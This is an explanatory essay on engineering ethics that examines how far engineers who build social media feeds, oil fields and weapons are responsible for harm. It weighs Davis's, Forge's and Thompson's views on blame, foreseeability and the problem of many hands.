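# Engineers' responsibility for harm in social media, fossil fuels and weapons

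## What it means to hold an engineer responsible

Engineering ethics deals with the duties of people who design, build and maintain technical systems. One of its long-running questions is how far these people are responsible for harm that their work helps to cause through the actions of companies, governments and customers. Critics blame social media feeds for political unrest and for harm to teenagers. Oil wells, refineries and chemical plants help cause much of global warming. Weapons kill people, sometimes including people nobody meant to kill. "Engineer" here means anyone paid to do this kind of technical work, including software developers, with or without a licence.

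People disagree about these engineers partly because they disagree about facts, such as whether social media feeds cause the harm they are blamed for, or what oil companies' staff knew. They also disagree about what "responsible" means. Two people can agree on every fact about an engineer and still disagree about whether the engineer is responsible, because one means "helped to cause the harm" and the other means "deserves punishment for it".

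### Three engineers and the people in between

In a hypothetical case, a developer at a social media company tunes the feed, the stream of posts that users see when they open the app. The feed uses engagement ranking, in which a model predicts how many clicks, comments and shares each post will get and the app puts the highest scorers at the top. The developer gives predicted comments more weight because a manager has set a target of more comments for the quarter. Data scientists try the change on a small share of users and report that comments went up, and an executive approves the launch. Outside the company, strangers write the posts, other users argue underneath them, and a fourteen-year-old starts to see more posts about dieting. In practice, people who design automated decision systems rarely see how the decisions affect anyone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing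 and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes, and the effects may come years later.

A reservoir engineer works out how oil moves through rock and, from that, how many wells a field needs, where they should go and how fast to pump. Her plan considerably affects how much oil comes out. But geologists found the field, the company's board decided to spend the money, a government granted the licence, and contractors drill the wells. A tanker crew, a refinery and a filling station handle the oil before a driver burns it as petrol, and the carbon dioxide mixes with everybody else's. The combined emissions contribute to a heatwave decades later, and her work accounts for a minute part of them.

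On 28 February 2026, in the first wave of US and Israeli air strikes on southern Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab. At least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents died, according to the law and security site Just Security. Many people had a part in the strike between the design of the missile's guidance and these deaths. Officers at US Central Command drew up the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the preliminary findings in the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The school had once been part of the Iranian base next door, which American forces were attacking. Many other officers would have had the job of checking the data, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026).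 Nothing in these reports points to a fault in the guidance, and the missile seems to have gone where the officers sent it.

Software comes into the case a second time. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of speed, had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, although the Pentagon's own target-development platform carried alerts about it (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If this account is right, somebody who built the platform had foreseen roughly this mistake. The formal investigation was to interview everyone involved, "from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike" (Michigan Public, 2026). That description leaves out the missile's designers, as most readers would expect. In July 2026 members of Congress were still pressing the Pentagon to publish its findings (Stewart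 and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

Such chains create what philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines this as a situation in which people can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any single member responsible.

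### Five senses of "responsible"

Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology, lists nine related senses of "responsibility" in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces* (2010). Four of them matter most in arguments about engineers, along with a fifth that combines several of the others.

Causal responsibility, the weakest kind, means having helped to bring about an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. Hurricane Katrina was responsible for the flooding of New Orleans in this sense, though a hurricane cannot be blamed. To blame someone for an outcome is also to judge that they did wrong and had no adequate excuse. A person can deserve blame even if colleagues, newspapers or courts never express it.

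Liability is a duty to pay, to accept punishment or to make amends. The law often imposes it on people who are not to blame. Under strict liability a person pays for harm that she caused without fault, and under vicarious liability one party, typically an employer, pays for harm caused by another's fault. Some philosophers hold that only those who deserve blame can be morally liable, while others think that having caused the harm is sometimes enough. Davis leans towards the second view, giving the example of a careful driver who hits a cat that has run out from between parked cars. The driver could not have foreseen this or stopped in time, but Davis thinks that because he hit the cat, he should still pull over, see whether he can help and perhaps call the police.

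Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others, and it requires much less than blame does. The philosophers van de Poel and Sand (2023) argue in *Responsibility beyond Control* that a reasonable suspicion that the person had some control over what happened is enough. If someone slaps you in the middle of a conversation, you may fairly ask why, even if the answer turns out to be a seizure, which removes the blame entirely. Similarly, one can ask the guidance designer to account for her work without having decided that she did anything wrong.

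Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair harm, whoever is to blame for the past. Van de Poel and Sand adopt the political philosopher Robert Goodin's account, in which a person responsible for a result makes sure that a process is in place to bring it about, checks from time to time that the process still works, and steps in when it does not. For the feed developer, this might mean watching for signs of harm after the launch, as well as for comments. If she did all of this properly, she would have met her responsibility even if the harm still occurred. People can also take on such duties without having caused the problem, and before they have much control over it, as Greta Thunberg did with climate change.

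Some familiar disputes look less like real disagreements once these senses of responsibility are distinguished. "Engineers are responsible for global warming" is plainly true if it means that their work is among the causes. The claim needs much more argument if it means that they are to blame, and still more if it means that they should pay.

### What blame usually requires

Writers on the subject commonly list four conditions for blame: a causal contribution, competence, a real choice and knowledge. Davis accepts that all four matter but denies that any is necessary. He thinks each one that is met strengthens the case for holding someone responsible.

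Causal contribution is harder to judge when several people contribute to one result. Van de Poel and Sand discuss an example from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson. Three people, unaware of each other, each pour a substance into a lake, and any two of the doses would poison it. If one of them had held back, the lake would still have been poisoned, so if contributing means making a difference to the outcome, none of the three contributed. Van de Poel and Sand think this must be wrong. They suggest a weaker test, that a person contributes if her dose would have made the difference in at least one possible situation, though they admit this may be too weak. An oil field is something like one of the doses, among a vast number of others. Van de Poel and Sand call it "eccentric" to hold each individual responsible for the whole of climate change. So the reservoir engineer has contributed, though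 to a tiny part of the harm. The guidance designer's contribution is easier to see, since the missile would not have reached the school without guidance. Whether the feed developer has contributed depends on whether feeds harm people, and researchers disagree about that.

Competence means the ability to understand and direct what one is doing. People usually excuse the very young and the insane because they lack it, although Davis points out that he did blame his four-year-old son for breaking a promise. All three engineers are trained adults, so competence does not distinguish their cases.

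It is harder to judge whether the three engineers had a choice. Most accounts excuse a person whom others forced to act, and none of the three sets the organisation's goals. Each might also lose a job by refusing. Davis distinguishes having no choice from having no attractive choice, and on the facts given here all three are in the second position. The feed developer could ask for another team, the reservoir engineer could leave the industry, and the guidance designer could do the same, though this would set back her career. Philosophers also dispute whether blame requires an alternative. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory van de Poel and Sand build on, ask only that the action come from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons. An engineer who would have listened to a good objection, had she considered one, meets that test even if her employer had someone ready to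 replace her.

Arguments about engineers' responsibility depend mostly on the knowledge condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates it with John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on the treadmill, and she falls and breaks an arm. It seems that John deserves blame only if he is aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow, and that he could do something else. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse.

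Philosophers disagree about how exact the foresight has to be. Some think John must have realised that Mary might break an arm, while others think it is enough that he realised somebody might get hurt. The difference matters a great deal for the feed developer, because hardly any developer could predict a particular girl's eating disorder, but quite a few could have guessed that some users would be harmed. The guidance designer knows from the start that her missile will kill people, but she cannot know whom. It is also well known that officers sometimes misidentify targets. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the highly automated Aegis defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

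Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. Suppose that John had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or walked past a sign that warned about the button. Most philosophers would then say that his ignorance is culpable and does not fully excuse him. A developer who declined to read her company's own research on teenage users might be in John's position. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* discusses the same problem using the example of an energy company's chief executive who does not realise that her strategy will produce billions of tons of avoidable carbon dioxide. If she could not have known, she is plausibly not to blame. The reservoir engineer's case also depends on whether she could have known, and the answer will vary with the decade in which she planned her field.

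The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that blame for acting in ignorance must trace back to knowing wrongdoing. If John is to blame because he earlier failed to inform himself, he must also be to blame for that failure, which means he must have known at the time that it was wrong. If he didn't know, his blame must come from a still earlier failure, and so on back to a moment when he knowingly did wrong. There may be no such moment, so a great many people whom we ordinarily blame would not be blameworthy. Critics reply that the argument excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds it the wrong food seems blameworthy even though she wasn't thinking of the allergy, and on Zimmerman's view people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they do.

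### Professions, codes and the public

Engineers also have duties because engineering is a profession. Schultz-Bergin's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* gives the textbook account, in which a profession requires advanced expertise, largely regulates itself and serves an important public good. Outsiders cannot judge the work for themselves, so someone who crosses a bridge has to trust whoever designed it. In return, the profession undertakes to keep its members up to standard. Courts rely on this arrangement to tell an honest mistake from negligence. They ask whether the engineer met the standard of care, meaning the quality of work that competent practitioners ordinarily provide in the same circumstances, and they hear expert witnesses from the field to establish that standard. An engineer who skipped a standard test therefore cannot easily plead ignorance.

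Professional societies write down some of their members' duties in codes of ethics. The best-known passage in these codes is the public-welfare clause. It is the first canon in the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, which requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The societies for electrical, mechanical and chemical engineers use nearly the same words, and the chemical engineers add protection of the environment. The code for software engineers is milder and requires them to act "consistently with the public interest". The Association for Computing Machinery, whose code covers all computing professionals, tells them to contribute to human well-being and to avoid harm. None of these passages specifies whether "the public" includes people in a country that someone else targets with a missile the engineer helped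 build.

The clause governs how engineers reason as much as what they do. Schultz-Bergin's example is Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's boosters. In January 1986 his engineers unanimously advised against launching Challenger the next morning, because cold weather seemed to damage the seals in the boosters, and Lund agreed. The Space Center wanted to launch, and Lund's boss told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven astronauts. On Schultz-Bergin's reading, Lund failed because he let the company's needs outweigh the astronauts' safety in a judgement he was supposed to make as an engineer.

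It is less clear whom the codes bind than their wording suggests. Schultz-Bergin holds that they apply to all practising engineers, whether or not they belong to an engineering society, because the societies only wrote down duties that already existed. Davis holds that engineers largely create their own responsibilities by taking them on, and that the codes are evidence of what they have taken on so far. He mentions programmers who call themselves artists rather than engineers. On his view, it seems arguable that someone who develops social media feeds and never claimed to be an engineer has not accepted the clause, though she may still have other duties as an ordinary moral agent.

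Harm can also be either the purpose of a product or a side effect of it. A side effect is harm that people foresee, or could foresee, but that is neither the aim of the act nor a means to it. Warming is a side effect of burning oil, and any harm that feeds do to teenagers is a side effect of the pursuit of engagement. A missile is built to destroy what it hits, but the children in Minab were killed by mistake. Philosophers who accept the doctrine of double effect think the difference between intended harm and side effects bears on what a person may permissibly do.

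## The view that engineers answer for the foreseeable harm of their designs

On one view, engineers are responsible for harm they could have foreseen, even if it was a side effect, someone else gave the order and someone else used the product. People who hold this view do not usually think that engineers deserve all the blame, but they deny that working for a large company or on a complicated technology removes their responsibility entirely. Michael Davis makes the fullest case for this. The philosopher John Forge asks how much a researcher can foresee, and Ben Green, who studies the politics of algorithms, responds to engineers who call their tools neutral.

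### Seven excuses

Davis considers seven arguments for excusing engineers from responsibility and rejects them all. His paper's title comes from an old vaudeville joke. A farmer hears his chickens complaining, comes out with a shotgun and asks who is in the henhouse. The hobo stealing the eggs answers, "No one here but us chickens." Davis thinks engineers give much the same answer when they blame "technology" or "the organization" for what they have built.

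The best-known objection is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for a harm when many people contributed to it. Davis replies that this is mostly a problem for outsiders, who cannot easily tell who did what. A committee member knows how she voted. She can also accept responsibility without knowing how much her vote mattered, just as President Truman accepted it when he said that the buck stopped with him.

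Disasters also tend to have many causes. The Therac-25, a machine for irradiating tumours, killed three patients and seriously burned three more. After months of testing, investigators traced the malfunction to several faults, including at least two significant software errors and a bad microswitch. Missing hardware interlocks, obscure error messages and poor testing made matters worse, and in at least two cases the hospitals were negligent too. The manufacturer began to investigate before anyone knew who was at fault, and Davis counts that as already taking some responsibility. He adds that blame does not shrink when more people share it. Several people can split the damages, but each may deserve as much blame as one person would alone.

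Davis, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, holds that what people call *the* cause of something depends on why they are asking. He illustrates this with the Garden of Eden. God says that Adam and Eve knew the rule and broke it. Eve says that God should have been clearer about the consequences, and Adam asks why the tree was within reach. Someone looking for a culprit would side with God, but an engineer should listen to Adam and Eve, because better instructions and a better layout might prevent the same thing from happening again. Engineers try to make machines foolproof for the same reason, even though foolish users are to blame for much of the harm they suffer.

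Engineers may also say that someone else would do the work if they refused. Davis thinks this is often untrue. Engineers share standards, so an employer who wants to break one has to find an engineer willing to do so. Even if the employer finds one, whoever approves a flawed design is still responsible for it. This reply works well for a bridge but less well for social media feeds and oil fields, since no engineering standard forbids building them and a conscientious colleague might take over the job.

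Davis answers engineers who say that the company left them no choice by pointing out that they chose their employer and can resign. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told its members to leave an enterprise of "questionable character" as soon as practicable. Companies also hire engineers for their judgement. If there were only one way to do the job, a technician could do it. Davis, who has watched engineers at work, reports that their superiors seldom look closely at what they decide. A large organisation limits an engineer's choices but increases the effects of those choices. Someone who designs only the riveting on a Boeing 737's wing will probably affect more people than someone who designs a whole small plane at her own firm.

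Davis concedes more to the argument from helplessness. One engineer cannot make her company adopt a greener process that raises its prices, because the market prevents it. But engineers can act together by writing standards that apply to every firm, or by asking insurers and governments to enforce them. Davis's abstract also lists an argument from "blind forces" among the most important ones, but no section of the paper has that name. The argument that an engineer is helpless before the market seems to be the closest match.

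On large projects many engineers do not know the whole system, and some say this excuses them. Davis answers that finding out how one's work fits into the world is part of good engineering. He allows for exceptions, since some military projects reportedly keep most of their staff uninformed and complex software may behave in ways no one could have foreseen. Even then, ignorance frees an engineer only from blame, and she still has to explain what happened and work out how to stop it from happening again.

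The last excuse is that technology is neutral. The same scissors can cut paper or stab someone, and their maker cannot control which. Davis replies that this excuses only misuse, not design flaws or harm from using the product as intended. Good engineers also design against misuse they can foresee, which is partly why most scissors no longer have sharp tips, and they monitor how their products are used to learn about misuse they missed.

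Davis thinks all seven arguments rest on the same mistaken assumption, that a fact such as the number of people on a project or the complexity of a machine settles who is responsible. People can take on responsibility voluntarily, he thinks, and engineers have long done so. He illustrates this with another joke. During the French Revolution, a guillotine jams above a priest, and the executioner declares divine intervention and frees him. It jams above a lawyer, who also goes free. Then an engineer lies down facing the blade and shouts, "Stop! I think I see the problem!" Repairing the guillotine was not his job until he spoke. He may be a fool, but people would trust him with their machines. Engineers as a group have earned that kind of trust by accepting duties that others avoid, and Davis thinks doing so is rational because it has given them a relatively well-paid occupation.

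### Developers who never joined anything

Davis shows that nothing stops engineers from taking responsibility, but not that any particular engineer has taken it. If an engineer belongs to an engineering society, one can point to the society's code. But many software developers have no licence and belong to no society, and the codes may mean little to them. Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, mentions a small experiment in which showing software engineers the Association for Computing Machinery's code had no effect on what they did.

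Other parts of Davis's paper close some of the gap. He thinks an engineer should at least be ready to explain what her employer does and to accept some of the blame for it, as she might accept some of the credit, partly because she chose the job and can leave it. The same is true of a developer who belongs to no professional society. Davis also thinks people have responsibilities they never agreed to. The driver who hits the cat has such responsibilities, and so does a passer-by who could easily save a drowning child. A developer with no professional ties shares these ordinary duties but lacks the more demanding ones that engineers have built up, such as keeping careful records, studying every failure and designing for careless users.

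One could go further than Davis and argue that developers already enjoy the benefits of the bargain. They earn good salaries, companies call them engineers, and millions of people install their products without checking them, so it seems fair that they give in return what engineers give. But this is an argument about what developers ought to take on, and a developer could reply that nobody offered her those terms.

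### What a designer can foresee

Forge's 2008 book, *The Responsible Scientist*, gives an account of responsibility that does not depend on codes or promises. It is about scientists, but most of it carries over to engineers. According to Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir's review, Forge rejects what he calls the standard view, on which people are responsible only for what they intend. That view would excuse almost all scientists, since hardly any intend harm, so he also holds them responsible for harm they foresee. A scientist who foresees harm and goes ahead anyway has shown that she would rather go ahead, harm included, than stop.

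Forge also holds scientists responsible for some of the harm they did not foresee. Scientists know that science affects people. They move between universities, companies and government laboratories, and they win grants whose stated missions promise public benefits. Someone who knows this much cannot decline to think about where her results will end up. Under Forge's "position-to-know test", people who were well placed to find out have a duty to look.

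The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had argued that scientists cannot foresee where their work will lead, because they can predict neither what they will find nor what others will do with it. Forge rejects the claim about findings, since laboratory work relies on the predictable behaviour of atoms, compounds and viruses, and a successful patent application depends on foreseeing what the invention will be used for. He partly accepts the claim about uses, because the outcome of genuine innovation, where several streams of science and technology come together, may be impossible to foresee. He concludes that scientists can sometimes, but not always, see where their work will lead. Engineers should be able to do so more often, because they nearly always work towards a use that somebody has specified.

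In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, the philosopher Heather Douglas writes that it is negligent to give no thought to plausible unintended effects, and reckless to recognise them and do nothing.

However, harm can be foreseeable even when a careful designer fails to foresee it. Suppose a new developer asks whether anyone has looked at a product's effects on children, and a colleague wrongly tells her that a review team has. The harm was foreseeable, but it seems wrong to blame her for missing it, since blameless ignorance normally excuses people. The view is more convincing if "answer for" means that designers must explain themselves and help to put things right. They deserve blame only if their failure to look was careless.

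### "I'm just an engineer"

Green describes data scientists who say they only build tools and others decide how to use them. One computer scientist whose facial recognition software drew criticism answered that anything can be used for good or bad. When critics attacked a paper that used neural networks to classify crimes as gang-related, a senior author replied that the work was "basic research".

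Green's best counterexample comes from the history of traffic. In the 1920s cars brought chaos to American streets, and many cities turned to traffic engineers for a neutral, scientific solution. The engineers retimed the signals to let cars flow freely, assuming that efficient traffic was good for everyone. This helped turn the streets into roads where pedestrians did not belong. Any timing would have favoured some people over others, so the engineers could not avoid taking a side. Green also retells Langdon Winner's story that Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island to keep out buses, and with them poorer and non-white passengers. Other scholars dispute that story, and the traffic signals are a better example anyway because nobody had to intend any harm.

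The same is true of the feed. If the developer gives more weight to comments than to "likes", posts that start arguments will probably rise. Even a feed that lists posts by date favours people who post often. Green does not conclude that engineers are fully responsible for how others use their tools. He thinks that would ask too much of them and give unelected experts even more say over how society works.

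Misuse by other people still worries many technical people. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024. The most common answers to an open question about their greatest worry were malicious use, at about 11%, and misuse, at about 10%. Someone who fears misuse can also feel obliged to design against it, so these answers do not show that the researchers think they bear no responsibility.

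### What engineers say about their own responsibility

Engineers have often said that others are responsible. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich, 2019) describes a 2011 study in which Szekely surveyed 1,076 IT professionals in Hungary and the Netherlands and interviewed twelve. Most thought they bore no responsibility for whether the systems they helped build or run were legal, and assigned that responsibility to management or clients. Most also said that if they disagreed with a decision about privacy, they would say so and then carry it out. An earlier study by Langheinrich and Lahlou found that some engineers thought privacy protection was not yet necessary in a prototype, while others thought it was no longer necessary because firewalls took care of it.

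Newer surveys give a different impression. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), a substantial share of the practitioners surveyed felt highly responsible for the ethical implications of what they build. This does not establish a trend, because feeling responsible in general is easier than accepting responsibility for whether a system is legal. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the developers of general-purpose AI "highly" to "primarily" responsible for dealing with nearly all of 24 risks. But "developers" seems to mean companies, so the rating is weak evidence about how responsible their employees are.

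Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, asked 217 software practitioners what they knew about how their code would be used and what they could do about it. About three quarters of those who answered said it was clear always or most of the time how their code would fit into the product, which counts against a general plea of ignorance. Only about a third said it was always clear how the code would affect users. 38% said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The sample came from a paid survey platform and does not represent the industry.

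### The feed developer and the reservoir engineer

Most of the seven excuses do not help the feed developer much. The neutrality excuse fails because people who scroll and comment are using the feed as she intended. She cannot easily claim that human behaviour is unpredictable either, since her model exists to predict it and the test on a small share of users showed that her change worked. Still, the effects of feeds also depend on smartphones, advertising and the social lives of teenagers, which looks a little like the convergence that Forge allows for. The most serious charge against her is that she checked only the number she had been trying to raise, when she could have asked the data scientists what the change did to the youngest users. If harm to them was plausible, she was negligent in Douglas's sense if the question never occurred to her, and reckless if it did and she kept quiet.

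The harm from a reservoir engineer's work is easier to foresee but harder to design away. Petrol is meant to be burned, and an engineer who plans an oil field today should expect the oil to add to global warming. Davis's remedies suit her badly. Engineers can blunt scissors or add interlocks to a radiotherapy machine, but no arrangement of wells will produce petrol that burns without giving off carbon dioxide. Her profession could act in principle, and the American codes for civil and mechanical engineers already tell members to strive for sustainable development, but petroleum engineers seem very unlikely to adopt a standard that forbids producing petroleum. That leaves her mostly with the rule of 1912, which means deciding whether the enterprise is of questionable character and leaving if it is. Reasonable people disagree about whether it is, because oil also heats homes and gets food to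 the shops.

### Asking too much of junior staff

This view may seem to demand too much of junior employees. A developer two years out of university does not choose the business model, and she has rent to pay. Green himself argues in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) that individual engineers typically have little power to change corporate strategy. Executives can hide the full scope of a project from the people who build it, and engineers who protest often resign or are replaced. Forge's reviewers object that he treats the scientist as an isolated individual, free of the competition, secrecy and pressure from above that shape real research. In the survey by Olson and colleagues, a quarter of those who had noticed ethical problems said they could rarely or never intervene.

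The best reply is to grade responsibility by what a person knew, how senior she was and how freely she could leave. This fits Davis's view that each of the usual conditions for blame a person meets strengthens the case against her. Forge says that acting in a corporate role mitigates blame "to a degree". *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) adds a limit on scope: an engineer should concentrate on the ethical questions in her own domain, within the constraints set by those above her. In its example, a team given the task of keeping birds off a property may have had no say in whether the birds should go, but it can still choose, for instance, between netting and poison.

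In the case of the feed, the executive who approved the launch would then have the most to answer for, followed by the manager who set the target and the developer who chose the weights. A new colleague who fixed a bug in the test software might owe little more than honest answers to questions. Responsibility also depends on how free an engineer is to leave. *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) points out that tech workers were scarce and therefore had power, which staff at Amazon and Google had used to protest. But scarcity can end, and it never did much to help an employee whose visa depended on her job.

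The three scales can also conflict. A junior analyst may have seen worrying numbers that her boss never asked for. If only actual knowledge counted, she would be more to blame than her boss, and executives would have a good reason not to read reports. So the grading has to count what senior people ought to have known as well as what they knew. The analyst's main duty is then to tell someone with the power to act. Most of Szekely's respondents said they would do that and then build the system anyway. That may be enough when the dispute is over a minor privacy setting. If the risk is to children's health and nobody responds to her warning, one objection does not seem enough, and an analyst who could afford to leave would have to explain why she stayed.

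## The view that responsibility lies with companies, governments and users

Others argue that engineers are the wrong people to single out, because feeds and oil fields do harm through companies that set the targets, governments that permit the business and customers who use the product. They say any one engineer contributes so little, and sees so little of the whole, that blaming her is unfair and does not help. Davis dismissed this argument from many hands as mostly a puzzle for outsiders. Its defenders think the problem is real for insiders too, because sometimes none of them could have been expected to do better.

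### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. So many officials shape a policy, at so many levels, that an outsider can hardly find anyone who formed it and carried it out independently, as Doorn (2011) explains in *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks*. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) extends the point to large organisations in general and argues against blaming only individuals or only the organisation. He argues that blaming only individuals either punishes some who could not have prevented the damage or lets a leader "take responsibility" without facing any consequences. If only the organisation is blamed, its members have to be treated as all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

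Thompson rejects individuals' plea of "I had no choice" on much the same grounds as Davis. He also holds that an executive who pleads ignorance can be responsible if she should have known that a drilling crew with strong reasons to hurry was likely to skip procedures, even if she did not foresee the specific lapse. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused all the environmental harm of the Gulf oil spill, but somebody caused the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well.

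Even so, he thinks that after investigators have blamed everyone who deserves it, the damage will far exceed all the individual faults put together. This is the main argument against singling out engineers, but it is less decisive than it sounds. Most people blame a driver who kills somebody while glancing at his phone, even though the death is out of all proportion to the glance. Thompson's point about hierarchy is stronger. The people who directly caused the harm were often no more to blame than those above them, and sometimes less, so looking for whoever touched the equipment last will tend to find the wrong person.

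Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues describe the problem as a gap in how responsibility is distributed. Their definition also requires that a group is responsible and its members are not. Whether the gap is a problem depends on why people assign responsibility. Perhaps nothing has gone wrong if the purpose is to punish the guilty and nobody is guilty, but the gap is dangerous if the purpose is to prevent the next disaster.

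Their main example is climate change. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they distinguish organised groups, people who act jointly, and "occasional collections" of people who have no common aim but could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent a harm. An oil company is an organised group, while the world's drivers look more like an occasional collection. A reservoir engineer who works for an oil company and drives a car belongs to both.

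An article in E-International Relations quotes the group's 2012 conclusion that "nobody is (in some sense) responsible for climate change" and objects that it leads to paralysis. The qualifier "in some sense" addresses much of this objection, because individuals can have duties concerning climate change even if no individual is to blame for it as a whole. Van de Poel and Sand, citing the same 2012 work, say that one of those duties is to ensure that countries reach agreements to limit warming.

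### Ten harmless changes

*The Problem of Many Hands*, from a course at Delft University of Technology, describes a laboratory researcher who studies a new fire-resistant material, a designer who makes it into outfits for firefighters, the fire brigade director who hired the designer, and a fourth person who washes the outfits. The material turns out to cause cancer when it touches washing powder, and an employee dies. The course concludes that none of the four can be held responsible. That seems too quick, since one might expect a clothing designer to ask how washing affects the material.

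A cleaner case is one in which people had no reason to ask. Suppose that ten teams working on one social media app each make a change in the same quarter. For example, one makes videos start by themselves, another sends a notification whenever a friend replies, and a third loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page. Each team tests its own change, without knowing about the other nine, and finds that teenagers who get it fall asleep three minutes later on average. Suppose too that teenagers can lose 20 minutes of sleep a night without harm, but no more. All ten changes go live, the effects add up to half an hour, and some of the teenagers start to do badly at school.

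The first of the four usual conditions for blame is a causal contribution. On the strictest test, a team contributed only if the harm would not have happened without it. Every team fails this test, because the other nine changes would still have added up to 27 minutes, which is enough to do harm. But harm needs only seven changes, or 21 minutes, so each team would have made the difference if exactly six others had launched. That satisfies the weaker test that van de Poel and Sand suggest. If harm had begun only at 30 minutes, all ten changes would have been necessary, and every team would have passed the strict test too.

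The developers also meet the next two conditions. They are competent adults, and each team could have dropped its change, though nobody had given it a reason to. But none of them meets the knowledge condition, because each team knew only about its own three minutes, which were harmless, and could not have learned the total. Their lack of knowledge is enough to excuse them, whatever one concludes about causation.

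Unlike any one developer, the company had all ten test results on its servers and the authority to combine them. It could have kept a group of users on the old version of the app and compared their sleep with everyone else's. It also earned the money from all ten changes. People can therefore fairly demand that it explain what happened, compensate the teenagers and prevent it from happening again, even though they cannot blame any of the developers. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be a moral agent that deserves blame. Thompson thinks the answer matters little, because governments can fine a company and the public can condemn it either way.

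If an executive decided to let ten teams measure their work separately, and should have seen the danger, she is to blame under Thompson's principle about foreseeable lapses, and the case is no longer one of many hands. But there may be no such executive, because organisations often take their shape from hundreds of small decisions over many years, and some of the people who made them have left.

The developers' own excuse is also weaker than it looks. In a real company, it would be hard to believe that a developer who had been there for a year did not know other teams were chasing the same number. And the excuse no longer holds once somebody adds up the results. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, imagines ten strangers in a subway car, each holding on to a strap. Without their knowledge, the straps are connected to a rope tightening around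 an innocent person's neck. No single grip adds a noticeable amount of pressure. When the strangers see a reflection in the window and realise what is happening, Placani thinks it is obvious that each of them should let go, whether there are ten of them or a billion. The ten teams should do something similar once they know, and it is easier for them than for the strangers because they can ask their shared employer to withdraw several changes at once.

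One of the ten might also have been careless. *Being implicated* describes a large group of people who pour a boat solvent into a lake after a normally reliable source has told them it is harmless. Adam pours in the same solvent knowing that it contains a toxin. The fish die, as they would have without his share. It seems right to be indignant at Adam's recklessness but not to blame him for the death of the fish. If everyone had known, each of them could fairly be blamed for the deaths too, because everyone's failure to care would have killed the fish. An engineer who suspected trouble and kept quiet among innocent colleagues would be in Adam's position.

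### Assigning the job in advance

Where blame for harm cannot be assigned afterwards, one can try to make sure that someone has the job of preventing it. Simply threatening more people with liability may discourage them from taking on that job, and Doorn recounts a real accident as an example. In 1982 a Texan television station commissioned a tower with an antenna. One firm, Antenna Engineering, designed the antenna, and another, Riggers, was to hoist it into place. The microwave baskets on the last section got in the way of the lifting cables, but the engineers declined to help the riggers redesign the lift. They also refused to let the riggers remove the baskets temporarily, because they had been liable when another crew put baskets back wrongly. The riggers then made their own extension for the lifting point and asked the engineers to check the plans. The engineers refused, for fear of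 being liable if something went wrong. The bolts failed and five people died.

The bolts were half as strong as they should have been, and their manufacturer settled out of court. But the riggers had underestimated the stress by a factor of seven, so sound bolts would probably have failed too unless the riggers had left a very large safety margin. The engineers, who kept to their contract and lost no money, were best placed to spot the riggers' error, but the liability rules had given them a reason not to check for it.

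Van de Poel's group proposes two other ways to fill such gaps. The first is to treat responsibility as a virtue. A responsible person takes on duties voluntarily and uses judgement when they conflict. In a chapter of the group's 2015 book, Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist argues that this requires care, moral imagination and practical wisdom, and that professional education should develop these qualities alongside technical skill. An engineer with these qualities at the antenna firm might have looked at the riggers' sketch anyway, and one among the ten teams might have asked what else was launching that quarter. But a company that rewards its staff for raising a number may not keep or promote people who ask, so the group also wants institutions that encourage the virtue. *Collective Responsibility Should be Treated as a Virtue* applies the idea to whole groups. Philosophers usually say that only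 groups with joint knowledge, actions and intentions can be responsible, and the groups behind large problems often have none of these.

The other proposal is a fair procedure for dividing responsibilities. In *A procedural approach to distributing responsibilities in R&D networks*, Doorn (2010) observes that colleagues disagree about when someone is responsible. One researcher may think she should explain a new technology to the public, while another thinks this is not part of his job. Doorn borrows a solution from the political philosopher John Rawls. Each person moves back and forth between judgements about particular cases, general principles and wider theories until they fit together, and people who started from different theories may still end up accepting the same fair terms of cooperation. She applied this to a team developing an in-house monitoring system that raised questions about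 privacy and security, and concluded that the approach can help people discuss what a fair division would be.

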